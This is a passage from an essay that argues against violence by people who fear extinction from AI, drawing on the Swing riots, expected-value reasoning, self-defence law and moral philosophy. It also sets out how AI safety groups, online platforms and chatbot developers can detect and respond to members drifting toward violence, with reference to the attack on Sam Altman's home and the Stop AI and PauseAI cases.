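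The helpful effect also requires the public to see the moderates as separate from the people who commit violence, which may be difficult for AI safety groups. Daniel Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's chat server, and Dossier calls the attackers the movement's "comrades" although PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence. Most people had probably never heard of either group, so a firebombing could be the first thing they learn about one. Yudkowsky thinks violence has already damaged the cause. That is plausible, but nobody has published a good measurement of support for AI regulation before and after the attack.

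#### The threshing machines of 1830

The best historical counterexample is the Swing riots, which began in England in August 1830. Threshing grain by hand could provide up to half of an English farm laborer's winter income, and threshing machines took that work away. Laborers rioted across 45 counties in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, according to a later version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019).

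The campaign seems to have worked, at least for a while. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) judged it probably the most effective machine-breaking of all, because threshing machines did not return "on anything like the old scale". *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier draft of the economic study, found that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The 2019 version omits that result.

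Hobsbawm could not tell how much of the success was due to the laborers. Many farmers disliked the machines too. Farmers in one part of Wiltshire put theirs outside for the crowds to break, and magistrates in several places had advised farmers to stop using them. The army put down the riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, although the government spared most of them.

Violence has therefore sometimes slowed a technology down. But the laborers needed only to keep machines out of their own parishes, because a threshing machine in Scotland did not take work from a man in Kent. A delay of ten winters also gave them ten winters' wages. Many of the machines' owners, who often made little money from them, sympathized with the laborers. AI companies, by contrast, are spending enormous sums to build more data centers, and someone afraid of extinction gains nothing lasting from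 keeping AI out of one county.

### How large stakes affect the sum

Dossier assumes that larger stakes make violence easier to justify. For a utilitarian, that is true only if the violence is more likely to help than to harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, perhaps by slowing a company down. It has a 30% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, for example by discrediting the campaign for a treaty or making companies more secretive. Otherwise it changes nothing. The expected change in risk is:

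(0.10 × −0.01) + (0.30 × 0.01) = +0.002 percentage points.

With eight billion people alive, an increase of 0.002 percentage points in extinction risk amounts to 160,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone hurt in the attack. If someone who also cares about future generations thinks extinction would be a thousand times worse than eight billion deaths, the expected harm is a thousand times larger too. High stakes magnify an act's expected harms as well as its expected benefits, so they are a reason to be more careful with an act that could backfire.

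The calculation does not prove that every attack would do harm. Swapping the two probabilities would give 160,000 expected lives saved, and no study could show that a change of 0.01 points was wrong. That is a good reason not to use such a calculation to decide whether to hurt someone. A person who is frightened, angry and already half decided can easily pick numbers that give the answer they want.

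Despair changes the calculation in a more dangerous way. Someone who believes extinction is certain will think nothing can raise the risk further. The 30% chance of doing harm then no longer counts for them, and even a tiny chance of doing good seems worth taking. This may be why "last resort" thinking is a warning sign in threat assessment. But this reasoning requires literal certainty, which nobody has about a technology that does not exist yet. Hubinger put the risk above 10%, which leaves a great deal to lose. Even Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, thinks a treaty could prevent extinction.

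### One mistaken person is enough

An attack requires only one person to decide in favor of it, however many others consider and reject it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it happens if any one of them thinks it is a good idea. The person who views the action most favorably is also the most likely to have overestimated its benefits.

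Suppose 1,000 people are frightened enough to consider an attack, that attacking would be wrong, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to attack. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them attacks is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore about 99.996%, and on average ten would.

Real people do not decide independently, since they read the same authors and react to the same news. These shared influences would make it more likely that nobody attacks, but also that many people make the mistake together. The 1% figure is invented and probably much too high, given how rarely people act on radical opinions. If the chance were one in 10,000 per person, the probability of at least one attack would be about 10%.

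Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. Someone planning an attack over AI ought to notice that thousands of people share the fear, that many of them know more about AI, and that almost none have concluded that violence would help. Yudkowsky, PauseAI and Stop AI all reject violence. An attacker who thinks they are cowards would have to explain why people who have given up careers or gone to jail for the cause would all fail to see an effective way to advance it.

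Someone who always followed this advice to defer to the majority would never blow the whistle or start an unpopular campaign. Deference makes most sense when an act is irreversible and harms other people, as a killing does, and less sense for something like a petition, which does little damage if it is mistaken.

### Whether lawful means have run out

The claim that no lawful means could reduce the risk is very strong, because one workable law or treaty would refute it. Yudkowsky proposes that the specialized chips used to train and run large AI systems be kept in a limited number of data centers and used only under international supervision. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. International controls greatly slowed their spread without a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought was the only way to stop every country from acquiring them.

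Chips are in some ways easier to control than ideas, since they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because several countries did acquire them and AI is far more profitable. A treaty might well fail, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it cannot help.

Legislators have also been more responsive than desperate people tend to assume. When the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from abroad. They later added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar regulations, and he thinks his answer may have influenced this.

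Peaceful protest can influence politics too. Dickens reviewed natural experiments, most of which used rainfall, and estimated a 90% chance that protests work in at least some contexts. Where it rained on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009, Republicans later won about one percentage point less of the vote. Rain on the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental spending years afterwards. Dickens had donated to PauseAI's American branch and says he wanted to find that protests work, but he also rejected a favorable study of Black Lives Matter protests because it failed a check for false positives. Changing vote share by one point achieves much less than a treaty would, but more than firebombing has been shown to achieve.

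#### Defending other people in law

An attacker might say he was defending humanity, as Paul Hill said he was defending unborn children. The law lets people use force to protect strangers under certain conditions. Broadly, the threat must be unlawful, the force must be necessary and proportionate, and in most American states the danger must be imminent, meaning about to happen.

Under California's standard jury instruction on killing in defense of oneself or another person, belief in future harm is not enough to justify the killing, "no matter how great or how likely the harm is believed to be". A forecast of extinction within the decade would therefore not justify it, even if the jury agreed with the forecast.

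Courts have also refused to accept that lawful options run out just because they have not worked yet. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador argued that they had acted out of necessity. A federal appeals court, whose rulings also cover California, held that petitioning Congress was always a legal alternative because Congress could change the policy. In *R v Jones* (2006), Britain's highest court considered the cases of people who had tried to hinder the invasion of Iraq by damaging equipment at an air base. Lord Hoffmann wrote that judges assessing whether force was reasonable have to take into account that people in a working state can take their disputes to the courts and the voters.

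Those defendants had not attacked anyone. If the defense fails for people who disrupt an office, it will also fail for someone who tries to kill an executive. Hill's trial judge did not let him present that defense to the jury.

#### Defending other people in ethics

Legal rules can be wrong, and many philosophers doubt that imminence matters in itself. Suppose a kidnapper has locked a woman in a cellar and plans to kill her in a week. If her only chance to hit him and escape is today, most people would say she may take it. On this view, imminence is a rough guide to whether force is necessary, because while there is still time, the danger may turn out to be unreal or someone may find a less harmful way to avert it.

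People who fear superintelligence could reply that their position is like that of the woman in the cellar, because a superintelligence might give no warning, and by the time the danger was imminent it would be too late to act. This is a serious reply, and it is why governments should act early. But the woman is justified in hitting her kidnapper because she knows that he means to kill her, nobody can come to help, and hitting him will free her. None of these conditions holds for people who fear superintelligence, so the reply does not justify an attack.

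Necessity also requires that the force would work. If another researcher would take over, killing the first one would save nobody, so it would not be necessary.

Another question is who may be a target. Jeff McMahan, a leading philosopher of self-defense, argues that people can lose their protection against attack if they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat and harming them is needed to stop it. An AI researcher's responsibility is hard to establish. Many expect their work to benefit people, some took their jobs to make AI safer, and each contributes a small part of a system that does not exist yet. Even a reckless researcher would keep their protection if attacking them would not prevent the harm. Guards, neighbors and relatives who might be at the scene have done nothing to lose that protection.

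### Moral limits that do not depend on the sum

Most people think some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. For example, almost everyone agrees that a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor and transplant his organs, even to save five patients. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called such limits side constraints, because they restrict what a person may do in pursuit of any goal.

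Someone who accepts an absolute constraint against killing innocent people can immediately reject the claim that extreme stakes can override ordinary rules. But many philosophers find absolute constraints hard to defend when the stakes are enormous. Michael Moore, for example, thinks killing an innocent person to save a few others is wrong, but that the ban no longer applies if enough lives depend on it. Eight billion lives would surely be enough. So the claim is not absurd, and critics are right that advocates should have an answer to it.

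The exception applies only when the act would avert the catastrophe. Moore's view might permit a terrible act that would certainly save everyone when nothing else could, but not one with a remote chance of a small benefit and a larger chance of making things worse. No attack on an AI company comes close to qualifying for the exception.

Utilitarians also have a reason to follow firm rules. In the 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that people are prone to convince themselves that breaking the rules would serve the common good, particularly when it would bring them power or status. Someone who starts to reach this conclusion should therefore suspect a mistake, even if they can't find it. This undermines Dossier's claim that utilitarian arithmetic sets no limit on the violence it can justify, because a utilitarian who knows how often people get these judgments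 wrong can decide in advance never to act on them.

### State force and private violence

Some critics say that Yudkowsky already accepts violence because he wants states to use force if necessary. In 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He has since said he meant using conventional weapons, as a last resort after diplomacy, against anyone who defies an international ban.

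He distinguishes the two kinds of force by whether people can predict and avoid them. Under good law, a company would know that it must not train a superintelligence and what would happen if it did, and it could stay safe by obeying. A firebomber follows rules that nobody else has agreed to or can look up. Moreno-Gama's alleged list included investors and board members, who could not have known which decision put them on it or how to get off it.

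One commenter on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. Governments can be capricious, and Parliament was arguably more faithful to English law than Charles I when it went to war against him. This is a good objection to trusting every state, but it does little to justify a lone attacker, who offers no published rule, hearing or appeal and is less predictable than all but the worst governments.

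State force can also reach further than private attacks. If the major powers enforced a ban together, a company could not escape it by moving or hiring new staff. This would remove the problem of replacement, which is the main reason private attacks would fail.

Lawful force can still be wrong. An airstrike on a data center could kill many more people than a firebomb, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Yudkowsky thinks North Korea, for example, would probably not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Someone can consider that risk unacceptable and still distinguish between enforcing a public treaty that warns every country in advance and one man trying to firebomb a house.

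### "What if the law refuses to act?"

AI companies have a lot of money for lobbying, and governments may fail to pass a ban in time. Telling someone to obey the law may seem perverse when the law allows everyone to die.

If political persuasion fails, it does not follow that violence would work. The United States and China increasingly treat AI as a military priority. Private attackers who wanted to stop it by force would have to defeat the police and armed forces of both countries, and of any other country that took over the work, which would be much harder than persuading a legislature. Even if violence did frighten politicians into acting, they would still have to pass the same laws and negotiate the same treaty, and the public would have less sympathy for the people who had asked for them.

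Defenders of violence can point to successful revolutions, such as the American one. The American revolutionaries formed representative bodies, stated their claims publicly and organized an army that could win. They also lacked representation in the parliament that governed them. Armed resistance may be justified under some tyrannies, but people in a democracy who fear AI can vote, publish, sue and stand for office.

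People who think petitions are too weak can also go beyond ordinary politics without hurting anyone. Employees can refuse to work on dangerous systems or reveal what their companies are hiding, and protesters can block a doorway and accept the penalty. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study in which disruptive climate protests increased concern about the climate, with no backlash in any part of the population. The fund has an interest in that finding because it pays for climate activism. Disruption over AI might also be less popular.

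Every nonviolent effort to prevent extinction could fail, and a superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who rejects violence has to accept that possibility, but violence does not guarantee survival either.

### Whether "it would not work" is a strong enough reason

Yudkowsky deliberately argues from effectiveness. He says that a moral appeal would not convince some people, but that the reply "It would not work" covers everyone. He adds that opponents who taunt advocates to turn violent must expect to benefit from it, so the taunts are evidence that violence would hurt the cause. That is a clever point to put to an angry young person, though many of the taunts are probably thoughtless mockery.

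A purely strategic rejection of violence is fragile because it depends on a forecast that violence won't work. Someone who became convinced that one researcher was irreplaceable, or who had read about the threshing machines, would have no reason left to hold back. A strategic rejection also gives possible victims little reassurance. An AI researcher would want to hear that the people who fear her work think killing her would be wrong, not only that it would be ineffective.

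This objection is right about anyone whose only reason is strategic. It is less fair to Yudkowsky, who also writes that he wants Altman to live without fear of any violence except the ordinary force of the law. His strategic argument is useful because it works on people who have already reasoned themselves out of their morals. A moral argument alone may not persuade someone who thinks billions of lives outweigh it.

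Advocates should therefore give both reasons, with the moral one first. After the attack, PauseAI said that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". That reason does not depend on what the attack achieved, so it would still apply if someone later found a case in which violence seemed likely to work.

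## What AI safety groups can do

AI safety groups can sometimes act before the police know anything is wrong, because their members may be the first to hear that someone has given up on nonviolence. Stop AI's members say Sam Kirchner told them he had. They kept him away from the group's money and reported him to the police, but they were slow to warn AI companies. PauseAI had much less information about Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had only posted on its public chat server.

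### How Stop AI handled Kirchner

The quarrel began on November 16, 2025, when a planning meeting broke down over the wording of messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, says he refused to give Kirchner money that evening because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what it was for. An alleged assault followed, and Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next day but said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

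Members called the San Francisco police, but the call led to no action. They expelled Kirchner and dealt with the matter privately for a few days, staying in touch with him until Thursday evening. On Friday they found his apartment unlocked and his phone and laptop inside, but he was gone. They then called the police again, warned the AI companies and named him in a public statement.

Refusing Kirchner the money was probably the most useful thing Stop AI did, because it took effect at once and didn't require Hall to prove anything. The warning to the companies came late. Stop AI later explained that it had not thought Kirchner was an immediate threat or had a weapon. But members had feared since early that week that he might attack AI developers, and he had allegedly just assaulted someone, so a private call to the companies' security teams on Monday would have been justified.

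Accounts of the danger differ. Stop AI wrote that it knew of no specific threat, while WIRED described a police recording in which Kirchner was said to have possibly bought weapons. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reported that he had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI's statement was more cautious, saying that the member had refused him money and was afraid he might get a weapon. People can easily repeat a fear as fact, so anyone making a report should separate what they saw and heard from what they suspect.

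Stop AI has also given more than one reason for his removal. In November 2025 it cited the assault and his renunciation of nonviolence. In April 2026, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, it said both co-founders had left after "provocative statements regarding violence". The explanations are compatible, but members need to know which kinds of statement will get them expelled.

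### How PauseAI handled Moreno-Gama

Before the attack, PauseAI's moderators flagged one of Moreno-Gama's messages as ambiguous and gave him a warning, according to the group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Fortune reports that he wrote on PauseAI's server in December 2025 that it was "time to actually act", but it is unclear whether that was the message they flagged.

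After the attack, PauseAI banned him. A moderator started deleting his messages, which was routine after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them. When groups ban someone, they should hide the person's messages from the public without deleting them.

Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's online forum several months before the attack. He introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

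Both groups enforced their rules, but neither has said that anyone contacted him privately to ask what was going on. Doing so might not have helped. Campaigners often say "it's time to act", and volunteers can't follow up with everyone who writes it on a public server. His question to Stop AI was more unusual, and the group should have sent a second reply asking why he wanted to know.

### Written rules on nonviolence

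Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, protesters promise to obey the law, avoid physical and verbal aggression, and report threatening behavior to organizers or the police. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* prohibits threats in all its spaces, with penalties that range from a quiet conversation to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. PauseAI's American branch has volunteers sign a nonviolence agreement and doesn't allow protest signs with violent imagery, such as blood.

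Before the Kirchner case, Stop AI promised in a written proposal that it would never turn violent and would condemn anyone who did. The same proposal recommended blocking roads and barricading company entrances. The group still favored civil disobedience in February 2026, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The climate movement Extinction Rebellion takes a similar approach. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Nonviolence* endorses direct action but asks participants to carry no weapons, wear no masks and avoid verbal and physical violence.

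| Group | Civil disobedience | Verbal abuse | Main reasons given for nonviolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Forbidden | Forbidden | Violence is wrong and would damage the cause |
| Stop AI (proposal) | Encouraged | No rule | Violence would not work |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | Encouraged | Forbidden | Principle, and nonviolence works better |

A rule on verbal abuse might have changed how Stop AI's members behaved. Transformer reports that in February 2025 one of them got on stage at a conference and called the speaker a "murderer", with an expletive.

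The reasoning in Stop AI's proposal is also risky. The group concedes that civil disobedience may fail too, but argues that it is worth trying "if we are all going to die". A member who decides that blockades have failed could argue that violence is worth trying for the same reason. After Kirchner disappeared, Stop AI said that it wished no harm on anyone, including AI developers. The group should include this statement in its permanent rules.

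PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking is easy to enforce because organizers don't have to debate which crimes are acceptable. Holly Elmore was entitled to keep her organization lawful by removing Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, but the drawback was that nobody in PauseAI could restrain them afterwards.

Civil disobedience does not have to lead to violence. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term in August 2026 for blocking OpenAI's doors. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, apparently meaning the first to serve a sentence. Kirchner was facing trial when he disappeared, so groups that encourage people to risk jail should check how those people are coping with arrests and trials.

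### Why people hesitate to report a friend

Eisenman, Weine and colleagues (2022), in *Community Reporting Thresholds*, interviewed 123 people in California and Illinois about imaginary cases, including a friend or relative who was a white supremacist targeting a nearby place of worship and a resentful employee who was reading about mass shootings at work. Most of the steps people said they would take did not involve the police. They would look for advice online, ask someone they trusted, try to talk the person out of it or find a professional who could help. Many were willing to call the police if the danger seemed serious and imminent and they trusted the officers to respond well.

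Many feared that officers would overreact and hurt the person they were worried about, especially if that person was Black or Hispanic or had a mental illness. AI safety groups should expect the same fear, because a member who starts talking about violence may well be in a mental health crisis. People's decisions were much the same whether or not the planned violence was political, so the findings plausibly apply to violence motivated by fear of AI too.

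Friendship can also make danger harder to see. Kirchner's friends knew that he was hotheaded and under strain, and that he often talked about AI killing his sister. They still believed his many public commitments to nonviolence. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote about feeling responsible for not realizing how far he might go.

#### What makes reporting easier

People want to talk to a human being. The Americans preferred a telephone call or a meeting to a website or app, although their average age was 31. CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) summarizes a study of 97 Canadians in three cities, who had the same preference. Most of them wanted confidentiality rather than full anonymity, because investigators can't get back to an anonymous caller. CNA recommends teaching people about early warning signs as well as imminent threats, and offering help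 to those who are worried but not ready to report.

Many people who fear that someone may become violent do not know whom to call. In Britain, *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017) found that even professionals considered the national reporting system confusing, and that the reputation of Prevent, the government's program against radicalization, made matters worse. An AI safety group could help by giving its members the name and phone number of one person to contact.

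#### After the report

People expect to feel relief after reporting someone, but also guilt, anxiety and fear for their own safety. Most of the Canadians wanted to hear whether the authorities had taken them seriously, and some thought they would need counseling. The police can't always say what they have done, so the group's contact person should at least check on whoever made the report.

Stop AI's members called again after their first call produced no result, but other people might give up. It would help to ask during the first call for a reference number and the name of someone to contact if things get worse.

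All of this research used imagined cases, and someone who says they would report a brother might not do it. CREST's *New international dimensions in community reporting of terrorist involvement* describes a follow-up project on the gap between knowing and doing, which will examine seven real programs that encourage reporting.

### Exit and mentoring programs

Someone who is drifting towards violence but has not planned a crime may need help more than a visit from the police. Exit programs help people leave violent movements, typically by giving them a mentor, practical support and sometimes therapy. EXIT-Germany, founded in 2000 by a former police detective and a former neo-Nazi, reports that it has helped more than 500 people leave the far right and that about 3% went back. These people had already decided to leave, though, and nobody knows how many would have stayed out without help.

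Britain's Channel program offers voluntary mentoring to people who may not have committed a crime. According to the government, most participants no longer raise terrorism concerns when they leave, but the panels that run the cases make that judgment themselves. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the member of Parliament David Amess in 2021, had been through Channel years earlier and met a mentor only once.

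In 2024 James Lewis, Sarah Marsden and colleagues published a systematic review of this kind of individual support through the Campbell Collaboration. They found many studies of how staff do the work but too little rigorous evidence to say whether it prevents violence. Better evidence will be hard to get because attacks are rare. If 1 in 100 participants would otherwise attack someone, a trial with 100 people in each group would see an average of one attack in the untreated group, so even a program that prevented every attack would produce a result that looked like chance.

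Mentoring is still worth offering, because it is unlikely to do much harm and can help with problems such as loneliness or unemployment. The mentor of someone frightened of AI should take the fear seriously, since calling superintelligence science fiction would probably lose the person's trust in the first meeting. A mentor who shared the concern but rejected violence would be harder to dismiss. *Grassroots community actors leading the way* cites research that peers influence young people's attraction to violence at least as much as relatives do, which is another reason to involve fellow activists.

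### A procedure for a worried group

After the firebombing, Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said that preventing radicalization had to be an "active, ongoing effort" (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). For a small group, that mostly means deciding in advance who will do what.

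PauseAI already has most of what it needs. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* provides for a named contact person, confidential records, temporary suspensions and referral to the police. It mainly protects people within the community, particularly minors, and has no separate step for a member who may be planning to attack outsiders. A group could add one along these lines:

1. **Notice a change.** Members tell the contact person if someone renounces nonviolence, becomes fixated on a particular executive or suddenly cuts off friends. They write down the exact words and the date. Extinction Rebellion UK asks for a written record within 24 hours and tells members not to investigate or confront anyone themselves.
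2. **Talk to the member.** A trained person, who should not be someone the member has quarreled with, asks directly whether they are thinking of hurting anyone, including themselves. This person never promises complete secrecy.
3. **Involve family or clinicians.** The member should agree to this if possible. If there is a risk of serious harm, the group may have to go ahead without consent.
4. **Restrict access.** The group suspends the member's control of money, accounts, contact lists and public roles until it knows more. This is a precaution, and the group should say so.
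5. **Call the police** if there is any sign of intent or preparation, and warn the likely target. Anyone can go straight to this step without asking the contact person.

The contact person's job is to decide who needs to know next, and they can ask a professional threat assessment team for advice if unsure. As a volunteer, they should not try to judge how dangerous someone is. The early steps have to be gentle because most people who say alarming things are harmless.

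#### An invented example

Owen, 24, manages a local AI safety group's bank account. After legislators drop a bill the group supported, he writes in its chat, "Nonviolence has failed. I'm done pretending." Another member saves the message and tells Ruth, the group's contact person, who calls Owen that evening.

Owen might tell Ruth that he is exhausted and wants to stop handing out leaflets and join a blockade. When she asks if he is thinking of hurting anyone, he is horrified, and there is no reason to involve the police. She makes a note of the call, suggests that someone else take over the account for a few weeks, encourages him to see a doctor about his sleep, and calls again three days later.

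Suppose instead that Owen avoids the question, keeps bringing up one executive and mentions that he has stopped going to work. He has not described a plan, but Ruth should suspend his access to the account that night and ask him if she can speak to his sister. She should also call a threat assessment professional the next morning, whether or not he agrees. If he won't let her speak to his sister, his fixation on a real person is a good enough reason to contact her anyway.

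If Owen tells a friend that he has chosen a day, or tries to get a weapon, the friend should call the emergency number first and then Ruth. Ruth then warns the executive's company and saves the chat. She should not call Owen to check, because that could put her in danger or make him act sooner. The friend is right to call even if the police find that Owen was only boasting.

#### Small groups and leaders

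This procedure is hardest to follow when the dangerous person is a leader, as Kirchner was. PauseAI's protocol calls for an outside contact in such cases, but the contact's name was still "to be confirmed". Several small groups could share one trained contact who belongs to none of them.

A shared contact might also connect warnings that look trivial separately. PauseAI received an ambiguous message from Moreno-Gama and Stop AI received a strange question from him, and neither group has said it knew what the other had received. But groups should not build a shared list of everyone who has said something worrying. Almost everyone on it would be harmless, and someone could leak it. The contact should hear only about cases that a trained person has looked into and still finds worrying, and should delete the records when the concern is resolved.

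### Whether to expel someone

Expelling a dangerous member protects the others and keeps that person away from the group's money and contacts. But the person can lose their friends and sense of purpose in a single day, and the people most likely to notice them getting worse may never see them again. According to McCauley and Moskalenko's idea of unfreezing, such losses may leave a person more open to violence, but this is a general theory, not a finding about expelled activists.

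The alleged assault justified removing Kirchner, since nobody should have to organize protests with someone who has just punched them. Members tried to stay in contact with him, but within hours of their last contact he announced online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Staying in contact reduces a person's isolation, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will know where they are.

In its public statement, Stop AI told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. One critic replied that Kirchner had to stop working on AI issues for good. Both positions are reasonable, because a group can bar someone permanently and still arrange for a relative, a clinician or a trusted volunteer to keep calling them. The critic also fairly objected that the statement ended with a slogan about winning, on a day when hundreds of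 people were afraid of being attacked.

Removing someone from a public role is a less drastic option. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after it emerged, according to Transformer, that he had earlier said the "proper reaction" to AI risk was to burn down AI labs. Nobody accused him of planning to do this. Even if he posed no danger, the center had good reason to act, because a spokesperson's remarks show supporters what an organization will tolerate.

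Groups should expel people who commit, threaten or prepare for violence, and suspend people from sensitive roles when the signs are unclear. They should not expel a member for despair alone, because that would teach other members to hide their despair.

### Whether to allow debate about violence

Banning all discussion of violence keeps people who advocate it out of a forum, but it also prevents anyone tempted by it from hearing why it is wrong. Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI about the rule, got his answer and left. If he had been wondering whether violence was justified, nobody there had a chance to argue with him.

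Unrestricted debate has its own problems. If people argue every week about whether to kill executives, newcomers may conclude that the question is open, even if most participants say no. Some participants would be trolls, and others might collect justifications for something they already wanted to do. Having such justifications is strongly associated with being willing to use violence, which is a reason for caution, although it doesn't show that reading a debate makes anyone violent.

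The best compromise is probably to ban advocating violence, praising attackers and discussing targets, while keeping a permanent page that explains the moral and practical case against violence. Moderators can send people to that page and offer to talk privately. A member who asks "Why shouldn't we use force if everyone is going to die?" should get a serious answer. If someone asks where an executive lives, the contact person should call them, and perhaps the police should too.

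### Whether peaceful organizing prevents lone attacks

PauseAI argues that without organized, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, told Fortune that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy that "much darker movements" could arise.

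It is plausible but unproven that taking part in protests makes people less likely to turn to violence. Studies of activism and violence contradict one another, and even where protesters are less violent, the reason may be that people who dislike violence are more likely to choose protest.

The two AI cases are also inconclusive. Kirchner allegedly renounced nonviolence after spending more than a year organizing peaceful protests. Moreno-Gama found both PauseAI and Stop AI before the attack, so knowing about peaceful groups did not stop him. But PauseAI says he attended no events and joined no campaigns, so his case reveals little about the effect of taking part.

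The cases offer some support for the claim that people who organize together are more likely to notice when one of them is in trouble. Kirchner's colleagues went to his home, called the police more than once and warned the companies. PauseAI's volunteers knew Moreno-Gama only as a username on a server and had no reason to visit him. Groups could invite newcomers from large public servers to small regular meetings where somebody would learn their names. A group with more newcomers than places could fill the places by lottery, then compare the people who got in with those who didn't to see whether the meetings reduce isolation and hopelessness. Attacks are too rare for this comparison to show whether the meetings prevent them.

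## What online platforms and chatbot developers can do

AI safety groups can look out for their own members, but many people who praise attacks on AI executives have probably never joined one. They post on Instagram or TikTok, where the company that runs the site decides what to remove. Chatbot users sometimes type threats into private conversations that nobody but the developer has seen.

Platforms are good at deleting copies of known terrorist material but much worse at judging a single angry post. Chatbot developers have become more willing to call the police since a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, but they publish too little for anyone to tell whether they report the right people.

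### Where people call for violence

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, older commentators mostly expressed sympathy for him. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that comments on Instagram and TikTok generally took the attacker's side. One called the attack good news and another said "do it again". *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) quotes someone who thought such an attack "should be a nightly occurrence".

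Neither writer counted the comments, and people who approve of an attack may be more likely to comment on it. But the comments appeared under posts about the news, not in AI safety forums. Alex Hanna, who studies the social effects of AI, told Roytburg that most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who feel let down. In a Gallup poll, about a third of young Americans said AI made them angry, and fewer than a fifth felt hopeful about it. A platform that monitored only groups worried about extinction would miss most of this anger.

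Jordyn Abrams's November 2026 article for GNET describes two kinds of anti-technology extremism on social media. Some extremists care only about technology and want to destroy either the whole industrial system or one part of it, such as AI. Others belong to an existing extremist movement and use complaints about technology to promote it. Abrams argues from selected cases that their posts can lead people towards violence. Moderators can often remove the second kind under existing rules, such as those against neo-Nazi groups, but those rules don't cover a frightened person who belongs to no movement.

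### What moderation achieves

The best evidence that removing posts can reduce violence comes from Germany, where a law that took full effect in 2018 threatened large platforms with fines if they left illegal posts online. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory after the law. Attacks on refugees also fell by an additional 1% for each standard deviation increase in an area's use of far-right social media. The effect is small, but the study measured actual attacks, which most studies of moderation do not.

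#### Shared databases

Several large platforms share a database of known terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. When one company identifies a terrorist video, it adds a hash, a short code computed from the file. Other members can then use the hash to find copies without exchanging the video itself.

The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, showed both the value and the limits of this. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked before anyone could see them. The other 300,000 got through, partly because people had edited the video to change its fingerprint.

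Hashes could help stop an attacker's manifesto from spreading, and GIFCT decided in 2021 to include such documents in its hash-sharing database. Hashes can't detect a new threat, because there is no earlier copy to match.

#### Bans and migration

In 2015 Reddit closed two large forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, found that more of the forums' users than expected stopped using Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Other Reddit forums that these users joined did not become noticeably more hateful.

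Some of the users moved to Voat, a similar site with hardly any moderation, where the researchers found 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming forum. That is roughly 1% of the forum's subscribers, who numbered about 150,000, but more people probably moved because they could choose a new name.

Forums built around a shared belief may be harder to break up. *Online Conspiracy Communities Are More Resilient to Deplatforming* (Monti and colleagues, 2023) compared the same fat-shaming forum with one for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. The QAnon users were much more likely to leave Reddit altogether for Voat, where they rebuilt their old network of contacts. Users from both forums became more abusive after moving.

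Platforms should ban people who make threats but leave a forum open if its own moderators enforce their rules, as PauseAI's moderators tried to do. Closing a whole forum over a few violent posts would be a mistake, because fear of extinction from AI, though far more reasonable than QAnon, could hold a group together in the same way. Peaceful members would lose a place to talk, and dangerous ones might move somewhere with no moderator to notice them.

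#### Recommendations and offers of help

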